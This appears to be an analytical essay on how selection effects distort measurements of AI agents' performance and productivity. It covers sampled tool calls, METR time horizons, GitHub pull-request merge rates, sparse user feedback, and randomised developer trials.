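Anthropic could not measure turns for agents that other companies build on its API, because it cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions. It instead drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, so a job that makes 200 calls is 40 times as likely to contribute a given sampled call as a job that makes five.

Suppose agents carry out 90 short jobs of five calls each and ten long jobs of 200 calls each. The long jobs are 10% of all jobs but make 2,000 of the 2,450 calls, or 82%. The average job makes 24.5 calls, but the average call in the sample comes from a job that makes 164. In general, if L is the number of calls in a job, the average length of the job behind a random call is

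E[L²] / E[L] = E[L] + Var(L) / E[L]

The over-representation is therefore greater when jobs vary more in length. An analyst who knew L for each sampled call could correct for this by weighting that call by 1/L. Anthropic cannot do this without session records.

This affects several of its published results. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. If the short jobs in the example are simple and the long ones complex, the share with human involvement is 85% when counted by job but 71% when counted by call. Software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, but Anthropic notes that programming agents often edit files repeatedly, so their share of jobs is probably smaller.

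Rare events need care because an action that is rare per tool call can be much more common per job. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If jobs averaged 50 calls each, they would average 0.4 irreversible actions, and as many as 40% of jobs could contain at least one.

### Tasks delegated by OpenAI's researchers

In September, OpenAI reported rising success rates for work delegated to coding agents. An AI agent judged the outcome of each session, and the rates exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

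OpenAI's November figures are stricter because they count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October, the figure rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increases can't be attributed to capability alone.

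OpenAI's other figures show how much researchers' choice of tasks could affect the overall success rate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the overall rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. However, a shift of 39 points would be extreme, and agents almost certainly improved over the same months.

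However, the growing volume of delegated work may have lowered the success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an elevenfold increase in agents' daily running time, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. If researchers first delegated the tasks most likely to succeed, an increase this large would have added less promising ones, and the published rise in the success rate would understate the agents' improvement.

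The two bands also allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. If each band is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Two points are too few to check whether the formula fits, but 2.2 hours is far below the 16 hours or more measured in METR's tests by May.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) takes this kind of gap as evidence that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time and finds that METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-based estimates are extrapolated from ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly.

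The 80% threshold also makes the ratio larger. In the rough October estimate, success falls slowly as tasks get longer (β is 0.66), so the 80% horizon is about an eighth of the 50% horizon. With β equal to 1, it would be a quarter. Comparing the two sources at 50% would therefore roughly halve the ratio but still leave a large gap.

Much of the disagreement with the Claude.ai result comes from the definition of success. Claude grades a job a success if it turns out well, even when the user had to correct a mistake, which lengthens the horizon. OpenAI stops counting a job as completed without help once a researcher corrects a mistake, which shortens the horizon. For its own research, Anthropic measures the share of work that Claude led, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human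 supervision. These percentages are not interchangeable, and only OpenAI's unaided rate resembles what METR tests.

Naam's argument is still serious, because OpenAI's researchers are expert users and had good reason to delegate well. If agents could do 16 hours of ordinary research work unaided, a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks would be surprising. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that METR's tasks have clearer goals than a research lab's work. Researchers may also have intervened in some cases unnecessarily, or because they changed their minds.

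### How evaluators select tasks

Defenders of usage data can reply that test tasks are selected too. METR describes choosing tasks just beyond what current models can do. This makes sense for measurement, because a task that every model completes or every model fails does not help to tell them apart. The revised time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), added 66 new shorter tasks to two existing collections. Without short tasks, the weakest models would fail almost everything.

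Choosing tasks because models fail at them biases the time horizon, but choosing them because they are long does not, since the horizon already takes length into account. Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 four-hour tasks, which gives it a four-hour horizon. The test's designers then drop 30 tasks that it completes easily, because those tasks no longer distinguish between models. The model completes 20 of the remaining 70, or 29%, and with β equal to 1 its horizon appears to be only 1.6 hours.

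The need for automatic scoring has the opposite effect. Companies have made rapid progress in programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America explains that this method works well where software can check the answer and less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. A test made up of checkable tasks therefore favours the work that companies can most easily train their models to do.

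The human times also come from a selected group, because METR bases task lengths on successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that taking failed attempts into account would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. For Sonnet 4.5, that would raise the horizon from two hours to between 2.6 and 2.9 hours, closing between a third and two thirds of the gap with the API figure even before accounting for how users choose their tasks. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times usually differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

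The growth trend is much less sensitive. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR gives different models the same tasks, so an error that makes every task look 30% too short affects all their horizons by the same proportion and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Logs don't have this safeguard, because users can bring harder or easier work to each new model. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. That would affect the trend, because recorded times would be too short mainly for the longer tasks, where the newest models are tested.

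METR also has the least data on the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a larger ratio than between the 19-hour and two-hour figures for Sonnet 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, that the best models completed nearly all of the tasks it had, and that the human times for many of the longest were estimated, not measured.

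In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on checkable software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how models will perform on research that requires deciding what is worth doing. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons as tests grow to include longer tasks, so that readers can check whether the time a task takes people still predicts how hard it is for AI.

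## Users who leave, attempts that vanish and outcomes nobody records

A log can also lose failures after users have submitted their tasks. Someone who gets poor answers may stop using the product, and someone who gets bad code may delete it without telling anyone. Both cause survivorship bias, the selection bias that arises when failures drop out of the data before anyone counts them. Other tasks stay in the log but have a missing outcome, because nobody recorded whether the model succeeded or because the record is inconclusive.

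### Wald's missing planes

The standard example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability* (Mangel and Samaniego, 1984) describes a series of memoranda in which Wald, a statistician, worked out how to estimate the chance that a hit brings down a plane when only the planes that came back can be inspected. In the less technical popular version, officers want to add armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armour the places that have none.

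In one of Wald's examples, 320 of 400 planes return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. The other 20 are lost. Someone who looked only at the 60 damaged planes that returned would conclude that hits never bring a plane down.

Wald assumed that only hits bring planes down, and that a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken. Eighty planes take a first hit and 80q survive it. Since 32 return with only that hit, 80q − 32 planes must have taken a second. Repeating this step gives the number that took a third hit, a fourth and a fifth. To leave no planes unaccounted for after the fifth hit, q must be 0.85, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down.

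The same reasoning works for individual parts of the plane. The chance of surviving a hit to the engines is q multiplied by the engines' share of the hits on returning planes, divided by their share of all hits. If q is 0.85 and the engines take 25% of all hits but 10% of those on returning planes, the chance is 0.85 × 0.10/0.25, or 34%.

Wald needed to know how many planes had taken off and how often enemy fire hit each part, and he could not learn either from the damaged planes. An analyst of deployment logs needs similar facts about the users and attempts missing from them.

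### Long-standing users

Anthropic's March finding about experienced users shows the difficulty. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 10% higher than everyone else's. Their raw lead was 5 percentage points. It shrank to 3 when the researchers compared users within the same narrow task, and was about 4 when they also controlled for model, type of use and country.

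One explanation is that people learn to use Claude better. Long-standing users more often refined their work with Claude over several turns and less often handed it over with a single instruction, which supports this explanation. Another is that early adopters were more capable from the start. Users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand for each additional year since they signed up, which could reflect who joined early. A third is that people for whom Claude worked badly have left. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, because its sample contains nobody who signed up a year ago and has since stopped using Claude.

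The average success rate can rise just because less successful users are more likely to leave, even if nobody improves. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 75%, so the average is 67.5%. Six months later, 40% of the less successful half and 80% of the more successful half still use the product. That leaves 200 people with a 60% success rate and 400 with a 75% rate, which raises the average to 70%.

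The covariance formula for submitted tasks gives the same result when staying replaces submission. The covariance between success and staying is 0.015, and dividing it by the 60% who stayed gives 0.025, or 2.5 points. The gap widens if satisfied people use the product more. If each of the 400 has twice as many conversations as each of the 200, the success rate per conversation is 72%.

For departures alone to produce Anthropic's 4-point difference, the more successful half of users would have to stay 3.3 times as often as the less successful half, not twice as often. This is harder still because Anthropic's comparison group includes everyone who signed up within the previous six months, and some dissatisfied users had already left that group too. But the result depends heavily on how much users differ. If the two halves had success rates of 50% and 85%, the average would rise by 5.8 points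 even if the more successful half stayed only twice as often.

Anthropic argues that its controls rule out simple versions of this problem, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of task. The controls don't account for differences between people doing the same task. Two newcomers may both ask Claude to value companies, using the same model in the same country. If the one who writes clear requests stays and the other leaves, the comparison within that task will still favour long-standing users.

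Following the same people over time would help. In the example, comparing each person's sixth month with their first would show no improvement. The early records would also show the effect of departures, since people who later left had succeeded 64% of the time and those who stayed, 70%.

Model releases complicate the comparison because they can raise everyone's success rate. Suppose the people who stay improve from 70% to 76%, while the first-month success rate of new users rises from 67.5% to 71.5%. If earlier and later newcomers are alike and better models help everyone equally, 4 of the 6 points come from the models and 2 from learning. Those 2 points describe only the people who stayed, and the people who left may have been the ones who were not improving.

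### Attempts that leave no record

Abandoned sessions are harder to interpret than abandoned accounts, because a user who closes the window may have given up or may have got what they needed. People also retry failed tasks. Suppose 100 people have one task each and 60 succeed in their first conversation. Of the other 40 people, half give up and half try again in a new conversation, and ten of those succeed. The log holds 120 conversations with 70 successes, a rate of 58%, although the model completed 70 of the 100 tasks. If half of the 50 failed conversations stop so abruptly that the analyst drops them, the rate becomes 74%.

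Programming agents leave a public record that shows how much such losses can matter. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a developer or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. Someone with control of the project then merges the change into the code or closes the request without merging it. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, with a cut-off of 1 August 2025. A more detailed subset covers 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 projects that had more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

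The dataset can include only work that reached GitHub and showed signs of an agent's involvement. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced its first version. The researchers searched for agents' account names, for code branches with names starting with "codex/" or similar, and for credits such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Code that a developer deletes before opening a pull request never appears. This omission matters most for tools that people run on their own computers, such as Claude Code, which accounts for only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

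Differences between agents' merge rates in the smaller part can partly reflect when each agent opens a pull request, as well as the quality of its work. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports a merge rate of 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. LogicStar, which tracks agents' pull requests, explains that Codex creates a pull request only after a person has approved the change, whereas Copilot opens a draft without approval. Developers can therefore reject Codex's worst work before it becomes a pull request, so those rejections don't lower its merge rate as they do Copilot's.

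Suppose developers give each agent 100 tasks and merge 43 changes from each. If they discard none of Copilot's changes beforehand, Copilot opens 100 pull requests and has a merge rate of 43%. If they privately discard 48 of Codex's changes, Codex opens 52 pull requests and has a merge rate of 83%. Private discards would then explain the whole published gap. If developers instead discard only ten of Codex's changes, Codex opens 90 pull requests, and a merge rate of 82.6% means they merge 74 of its 100 changes, compared with 43 of Copilot's. AIDev doesn't count discarded changes, so its data are consistent with both cases.

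The speed of merging suggests that developers make many decisions before the pull request is opened. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) gives a median time to completion of 0.02 hours (just over a minute) for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that developers merged 57.7% of the agents' successful pull requests within six minutes. Only 39.7% of agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from anyone other than the account that opened them. Some of the quick merges may be careless, but a developer who has already read the code can also merge it right away.

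The agents also get different work. Maintainers typically give Copilot an existing issue, such as a bug report. In the first version of AIDev, bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's pull requests and 27% of Codex's. Documentation, which is easier to get accepted, made up 10% of Copilot's and 21% of Codex's. Developers accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation pull requests and 65.3% of its pull requests overall. If Codex had Copilot's share of documentation and the rest of its work stayed the same, its overall rate would fall by only about 3 points. Documentation explains little of the gap between the two agents' acceptance rates, though their bug fixes might also have differed in difficulty.

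Analysts can also lose attempts when they filter the data. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only closed pull requests that came from projects with permissive licences and had at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. Copilot's acceptance rate is 68.0% in the filtered data, 25 points higher than in the unfiltered data. The filter removed more than half of Copilot's pull requests, and the published rates imply that developers had merged only about 23% of those. Requiring a review makes sense in a study of how reviewers judge code, but the resulting rate overstates how often Copilot's work is useful because it excludes work that nobody reviewed.

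Reviewing habits have changed since AIDev's cut-off. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of about 14%. The median time to merge rose from around 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours. If reviewers now publicly reject the kind of work that developers used to discard privately, merge rates could fall even as the agents improve.

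### When a decision determines which outcomes exist

Even a complete list of pull requests would not show how good the rejected code was. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, in a paper of that name. Their main example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Only a released defendant can fail to appear in court, so researchers who want to test an algorithm against the judge's decisions have no outcomes for the people the judge jailed. They can't simply use the outcomes of released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have relied on something outside the file, such as the defendant's behavior in court.

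Software has the same problem. A merged change may crash the program a week later, but nobody learns whether a rejected change would have done so. Rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises work by Ehsani and colleagues, who labelled agents' rejected pull requests by hand and found that most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicated work, or failed builds or tests. Rejection also depends on the project. Russo compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same 280 projects and found that rejection rates varied more between projects for agents than for people.

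Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a solution called contraction, which works when decision-makers differ in strictness and receive cases at random. Suppose a software project assigns pull requests to reviewers at random, and its most lenient reviewer merges 90 out of 100. The maintainers want to know how many faulty changes they would accept if a model grader selected 60 of the 100 to merge instead. They take the 90 merged changes, remove the 30 that the grader scores lowest, and count how many of the remaining 60 later caused a failure.

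The method assumes that the grader would also have rejected the ten changes that the lenient reviewer turned down. It cannot test a grader that would merge more than 90 changes, because the extra changes have no outcomes. It also does not fit AIDev well, because developers who screen their own agents' code did not receive that code at random.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Some companies ask users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Few users click, and dissatisfied ones tend to click more often. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system for which the feedback suggested a quality of 34% when the true figure was 83%.

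The example comes from Gupta and Morandi's (2025) *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a public disclosure of their own correction system. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the 83% as "recovered", so it appears to be a corrected estimate, not a count of conversations that people graded. If dissatisfaction were the only cause of the gap, dissatisfied users would have to click 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. Differences between topics could account for part of the gap, since the cited selection rates varied by a factor of more than 28 between types of interaction.

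Morandi and Viswanathan's method groups conversations by topic, estimates the success rate within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of the feedback. This stops coding from dominating the result if users rate coding answers far more often than recipes. The basic version assumes that, within a topic, success has no effect on whether a user gives feedback.

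That assumption is doubtful, and without it the clicks alone don't determine the success rate. Suppose a topic has 1,000 conversations, with 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Perhaps 800 users were satisfied and 5% of them clicked, while 200 were dissatisfied and 30% clicked. Or perhaps 400 were satisfied and 600 dissatisfied, and 10% of each group clicked. Both fit the data exactly, but the success rate is 80% in the first case and 40% in the second.

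The preferred version of the method therefore assumes that satisfied users have a typical click rate of about 7% and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, with a fairly wide margin around both numbers. If the ratio is exactly 2.5, the success rate in the example is 62.5%.

To test the method, Morandi and Viswanathan used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four model answers each and scores from GPT-4. They counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 7 out of 10, then hid the scores and simulated users who clicked more often after bad answers. The true success rate was 62.5%. In the main test, where dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click, the methods gave these results:

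| Method | Estimated success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the clicks | 26.2% | 36 points |
| Basic version, weighted by topic | 36.4% | 26 points |
| With assumptions about clicking | 54.8% | 8 points |

The 95% interval for the preferred version ran from 37.6% to 72.0%. It contained the true rate in all 50 repeated simulations, whereas the basic version's much narrower interval never did. As the simulated bias grew from none to a maximum ratio of 30, the error in the average of the clicks rose from 2.5 to 43 points. (The abstract gives the lower figure as 25, but the detailed results show 2.5.) The preferred version's error stayed between 4 and 13 points. With no difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, it was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the average of the clicks, so the correction made the estimate worse.

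The test also favoured the method. The simulator drew satisfied users' click rates from a range of 2% to 12%, whose average, 7%, is exactly the value the method assumes. The topic-sorting step discarded 49% of the answers because their prompts did not fit a dense enough group, so the results don't cover unusual requests. The clicks came from a simulation based on GPT-4's scores, not from real users.

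A company with real users would have to choose the click rates itself. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating them from a dashboard, using a rough guess that half of all conversations succeed. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, this gives click rates of 10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied users, a ratio of 2. But using these rates to estimate how many users were satisfied returns the original guess of half, whatever the dashboard shows.

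Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the wide margins make the guess harmless. They calculate that if the true success rate is anywhere from 30% to 70%, the ratio in this example could be anything from 0.9 to 4.7. That range is too wide for the dashboard to show whether the product is good or bad. They also recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of human-graded conversations, which is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on who clicked.

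### How far missing outcomes could move a result

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest success rates that the data allow without guessing why outcomes are missing. OpenAI's charts of its researchers' success with coding agents leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 30% of sessions were uncertain and 60% of the rest succeeded. The true success rate would be 42% (0.7 × 60%) if every uncertain session failed and 72% if every one succeeded.

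In general, if a share m of outcomes is missing and a share p of the known ones are successes, the true success rate lies between

(1 − m) × p and (1 − m) × p + m

The width of the range is m, the share of outcomes that are missing, so a larger log with the same share missing has an equally wide range. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about why the outcomes are missing, but the known grades must be correct.

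Changes over time need the same treatment. Suppose the reported success rate rises from 60% to 75% while the share of uncertain sessions falls from 30% to 10%. The true rate lies between 42% and 72% in the earlier period and between 67.5% and 77.5% in the later one. These ranges overlap, so the true rate may not have risen. But for it to have fallen, more than 85% of the uncertain sessions in the earlier period must have succeeded, compared with 60% of the others, which is hard to believe. The modest assumption that uncertain sessions succeed at least half as often as the others, and at most equally often, narrows the earlier range to between 51% and 60%.

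The first version of AIDev provides a real case. When the researchers collected the data in June 2025, many pull requests were neither merged nor rejected. Treating all of these as eventual rejections, and then all as eventual merges, gives the following ranges for projects with at least 500 stars:

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Undecided | Possible final merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 76.8–83.9% |
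| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 65.3–78.7% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 52.5–67.3% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 51.4–78.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 48.9–51.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 38.2–67.9% |

People's pull requests are certain to end up with a higher merge rate than Copilot's, Claude Code's and Devin's, but not necessarily than Codex's or Cursor's. Copilot has the lowest merge rate when all pull requests are counted. LogicStar instead divides merged pull requests by closed ones, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also collects only closed pull requests. By that measure, Copilot's rate is 54%, ahead of Devin's 50%.

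Counting undecided pull requests as failures understates the success of an agent whose work takes longer to review. Copilot's merged pull requests had taken a median of 17.2 hours, compared with 4.6 hours for its rejected ones, so some of the undecided ones may have been on their way to being merged. Russo notes that in the later version of AIDev, the last recorded closure came less than four hours after the newest pull request opened. Leaving undecided pull requests out, however, overstates the success of an agent whose work reviewers ignore.

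Worst-case bounds are of little use when most outcomes are missing. If 5% of users leave feedback and 34% of it is positive, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 96.7%. The range is usually wider still for potential tasks that nobody submitted. If a log covers 1% of potential tasks and shows a 60% success rate, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%. Calculating the bounds also requires a count of the missing outcomes, and there is no such count for harm that nobody noticed.

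The range shrinks quickly if someone investigates a random sample of the missing cases. In the example where 30% of sessions are uncertain, suppose reviewers pick 100 of those at random, find out what happened by asking the users or running the code, and conclude that 40 succeeded. The estimated success rate for all sessions is then 42% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. But the reviewers have to settle every case in the sample, because leaving out the hardest ones would recreate the original problem.

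## Time savings when developers choose the tasks

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a person's output or speed. If a task takes T₁ hours with AI and would have taken T₀ hours without it, the uplift in speed is T₀/T₁, but a log can supply only T₁. Reviewers can sometimes find out later whether a logged task succeeded, but they cannot find out T₀, because nobody did the task without AI.

Analysts who work from logs therefore have to guess T₀. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models estimate how much work the code of OpenAI's Codex agent would have taken without AI. It acknowledges that the estimates are noisy and that it has no measured unaided times to check them against. A randomised trial can supply such times, because chance decides which tasks people do without AI. METR has run two such trials with developers, and in the second the developers' choices biased the result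 despite the randomisation.

### The first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

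The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so access to AI could not change which tasks counted. Trials that count lines of code or pull requests don't have this protection, because AI can make code longer or split one job into several without getting more done.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. On raw averages, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer, but the tasks randomly assigned to that group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%.

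Selection already affected this trial to some extent. The researchers asked developers to split up tasks of more than two hours, and one participant described the tasks as "sampled from the small end" of normal work. Becker and colleagues could not tell which way this biased the result, because short, well-defined tasks suit both AI and experts who know the code. The models are now long out of date, so the trial is mainly useful as evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

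### How selection entered the second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. The table gives the estimates from METR (2026) for both trials, with each change in time converted to a speed.

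| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% reflects a different group of people as well as better tools, since only ten of the original 16 took part again.

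Assigning tasks by coin flip makes the two groups comparable only among tasks submitted by developers who joined the trial. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. They presumably expected AI to save them the most time. If they were right, their absence makes the measured average saving smaller than the true one.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined the trial told METR that they had kept some tasks out of it because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

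Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. With AI, all ten tasks take 14 hours instead of 20, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up and only one of the four that it does, the trial will find a saving of 11% on average (12.5 hours instead of 14). This is correct for the seven submitted tasks but far too low for all ten.

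METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier about which tasks they submitted. A developer who submits a task that takes two hours with AI or 20 without has an even chance of having to do it either way, so it takes 11 hours on average, nine more than with AI. At $50 an hour, the developer earns an average of $550, or $61 for each extra hour. At the old rate, that would have been $183 for each extra hour.

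Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. This is a worse problem than withholding tasks, because the two groups then differ even among the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose each group has five easy tasks, which take an hour by hand and 0.8 hours with AI, and five hard ones, which take five hours by hand and two with AI. The averages are 3 hours without AI and 1.4 with it, a saving of 53%. If developers abandon three of the hard tasks in the no-AI group, its average falls to 2.1 hours and the saving appears to be 35%. Adjusting for predicted difficulty would correct the bias in this example, but not if developers abandoned tasks that turned out harder than they had predicted.

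METR calls its result a likely lower bound because the missing developers and withheld tasks both make the saving look too small. Unfinished tasks can also lower the estimate, as in the example, but METR judged them a less severe problem and did not base the lower bound on them.

Two further problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers produced different work with AI, for example with more or fewer tests. Others worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent takes an hour and the developer spends 15 minutes instructing and checking it, the developer could record 75 minutes, which makes AI look slow, or 15, which makes it look fast.

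### How far the true saving could lie above the bound

The argument for a lower bound depends on developers knowing where AI helps, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they do. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, withholding tasks would not bias the estimate.

An independent reanalysis of the second trial's public data put the saving at 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest. This pattern is what we would expect if METR's argument is right, but the evidence is weak. The analyst published no margins of error and had tried other ways of splitting the tasks in search of large differences. A rough adjustment raised the estimated overall saving to 20% by assuming that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases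 in the trial.

The submitted tasks cannot show how much time AI saves on work more extreme than any of them. The overall saving also depends on how much work developers withhold. Suppose AI saves 4% on submitted tasks and 90% on withheld ones, as in the developer's example of a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If withheld tasks make up 10% of all the work, measured in hours without AI, the overall saving is 13%. If they make up 30%, the saving is 30%. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias for the average developer. The bias could be much larger for people who now use AI for nearly everything.

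### The transcripts of seven employees

In another study, METR estimated time savings from logs alone, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It estimated the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed a message. A window counted only once, even if several sessions were running. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-4o shorten long transcripts, then had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful part of the work.

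Dividing the second time by the first gave savings of about 1.5 times for the person at the bottom of the range and 13 times for the person at the top. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real uplift, for several reasons:

- The staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help. If someone codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, the uplift for the whole day is 2.5 times.
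- The time estimates were probably too long. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. They were typically within a factor of two or three, but most were longer than the human figure. The staff are also faster at their own specialities than a typical experienced engineer.
- Some of the work was not worth doing by hand. One employee reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

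The bound is soft because a person could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, and because errors in the time estimates can go either way. Counting ten-minute windows is also a crude measure of working time. Someone who sends a message, reads code for half an hour and then replies may be counted as working for only 20 minutes, which inflates the estimated saving. A single short message counts as a full ten minutes, which reduces it.

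The person with the highest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time that METR's trials would not measure, because the trials were built around single tasks. It may also produce more work of little value.

### Tasks that people do because AI made them cheap

METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it much faster "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an employee spends half an hour with Claude building a chart of a project's dependencies that would take ten hours by hand. The transcript shows a 20-fold saving. But if the employee would have spent at most one hour on the chart, it was worth no more than an hour of their work, and the real gain is at most twofold.

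In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) generalized this result. For example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each by hand and one hour with AI. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so it is best to spend half the day on each. The engineer completes four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day without AI, and four of each with AI.

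| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (4 documents, 0.8 code changes) | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.67x |
| Value of a day's work | 1.79 | 4 | 2.24x |
| Time for the new tasks (4 documents, 4 code changes) | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3x |

The uplift in value always falls between the other two figures if people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI speeds up each one. With AI, the engineer could finish the old work in 4.8 hours and spend the rest of the day on more of the same, so the value must be at least 1.67 times as high. Switching to work that AI speeds up more can only add to this. Without AI, the engineer could do the new day's work in 24 hours, and might find a better use for that time, so AI is worth no more than tripling the engineer's working hours.

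The ranking can fail when people misjudge how AI affects their speed, as the developers in the first trial did. If someone switches to tasks that AI actually slows down, their uplift could be lower on the new tasks than on the old ones.

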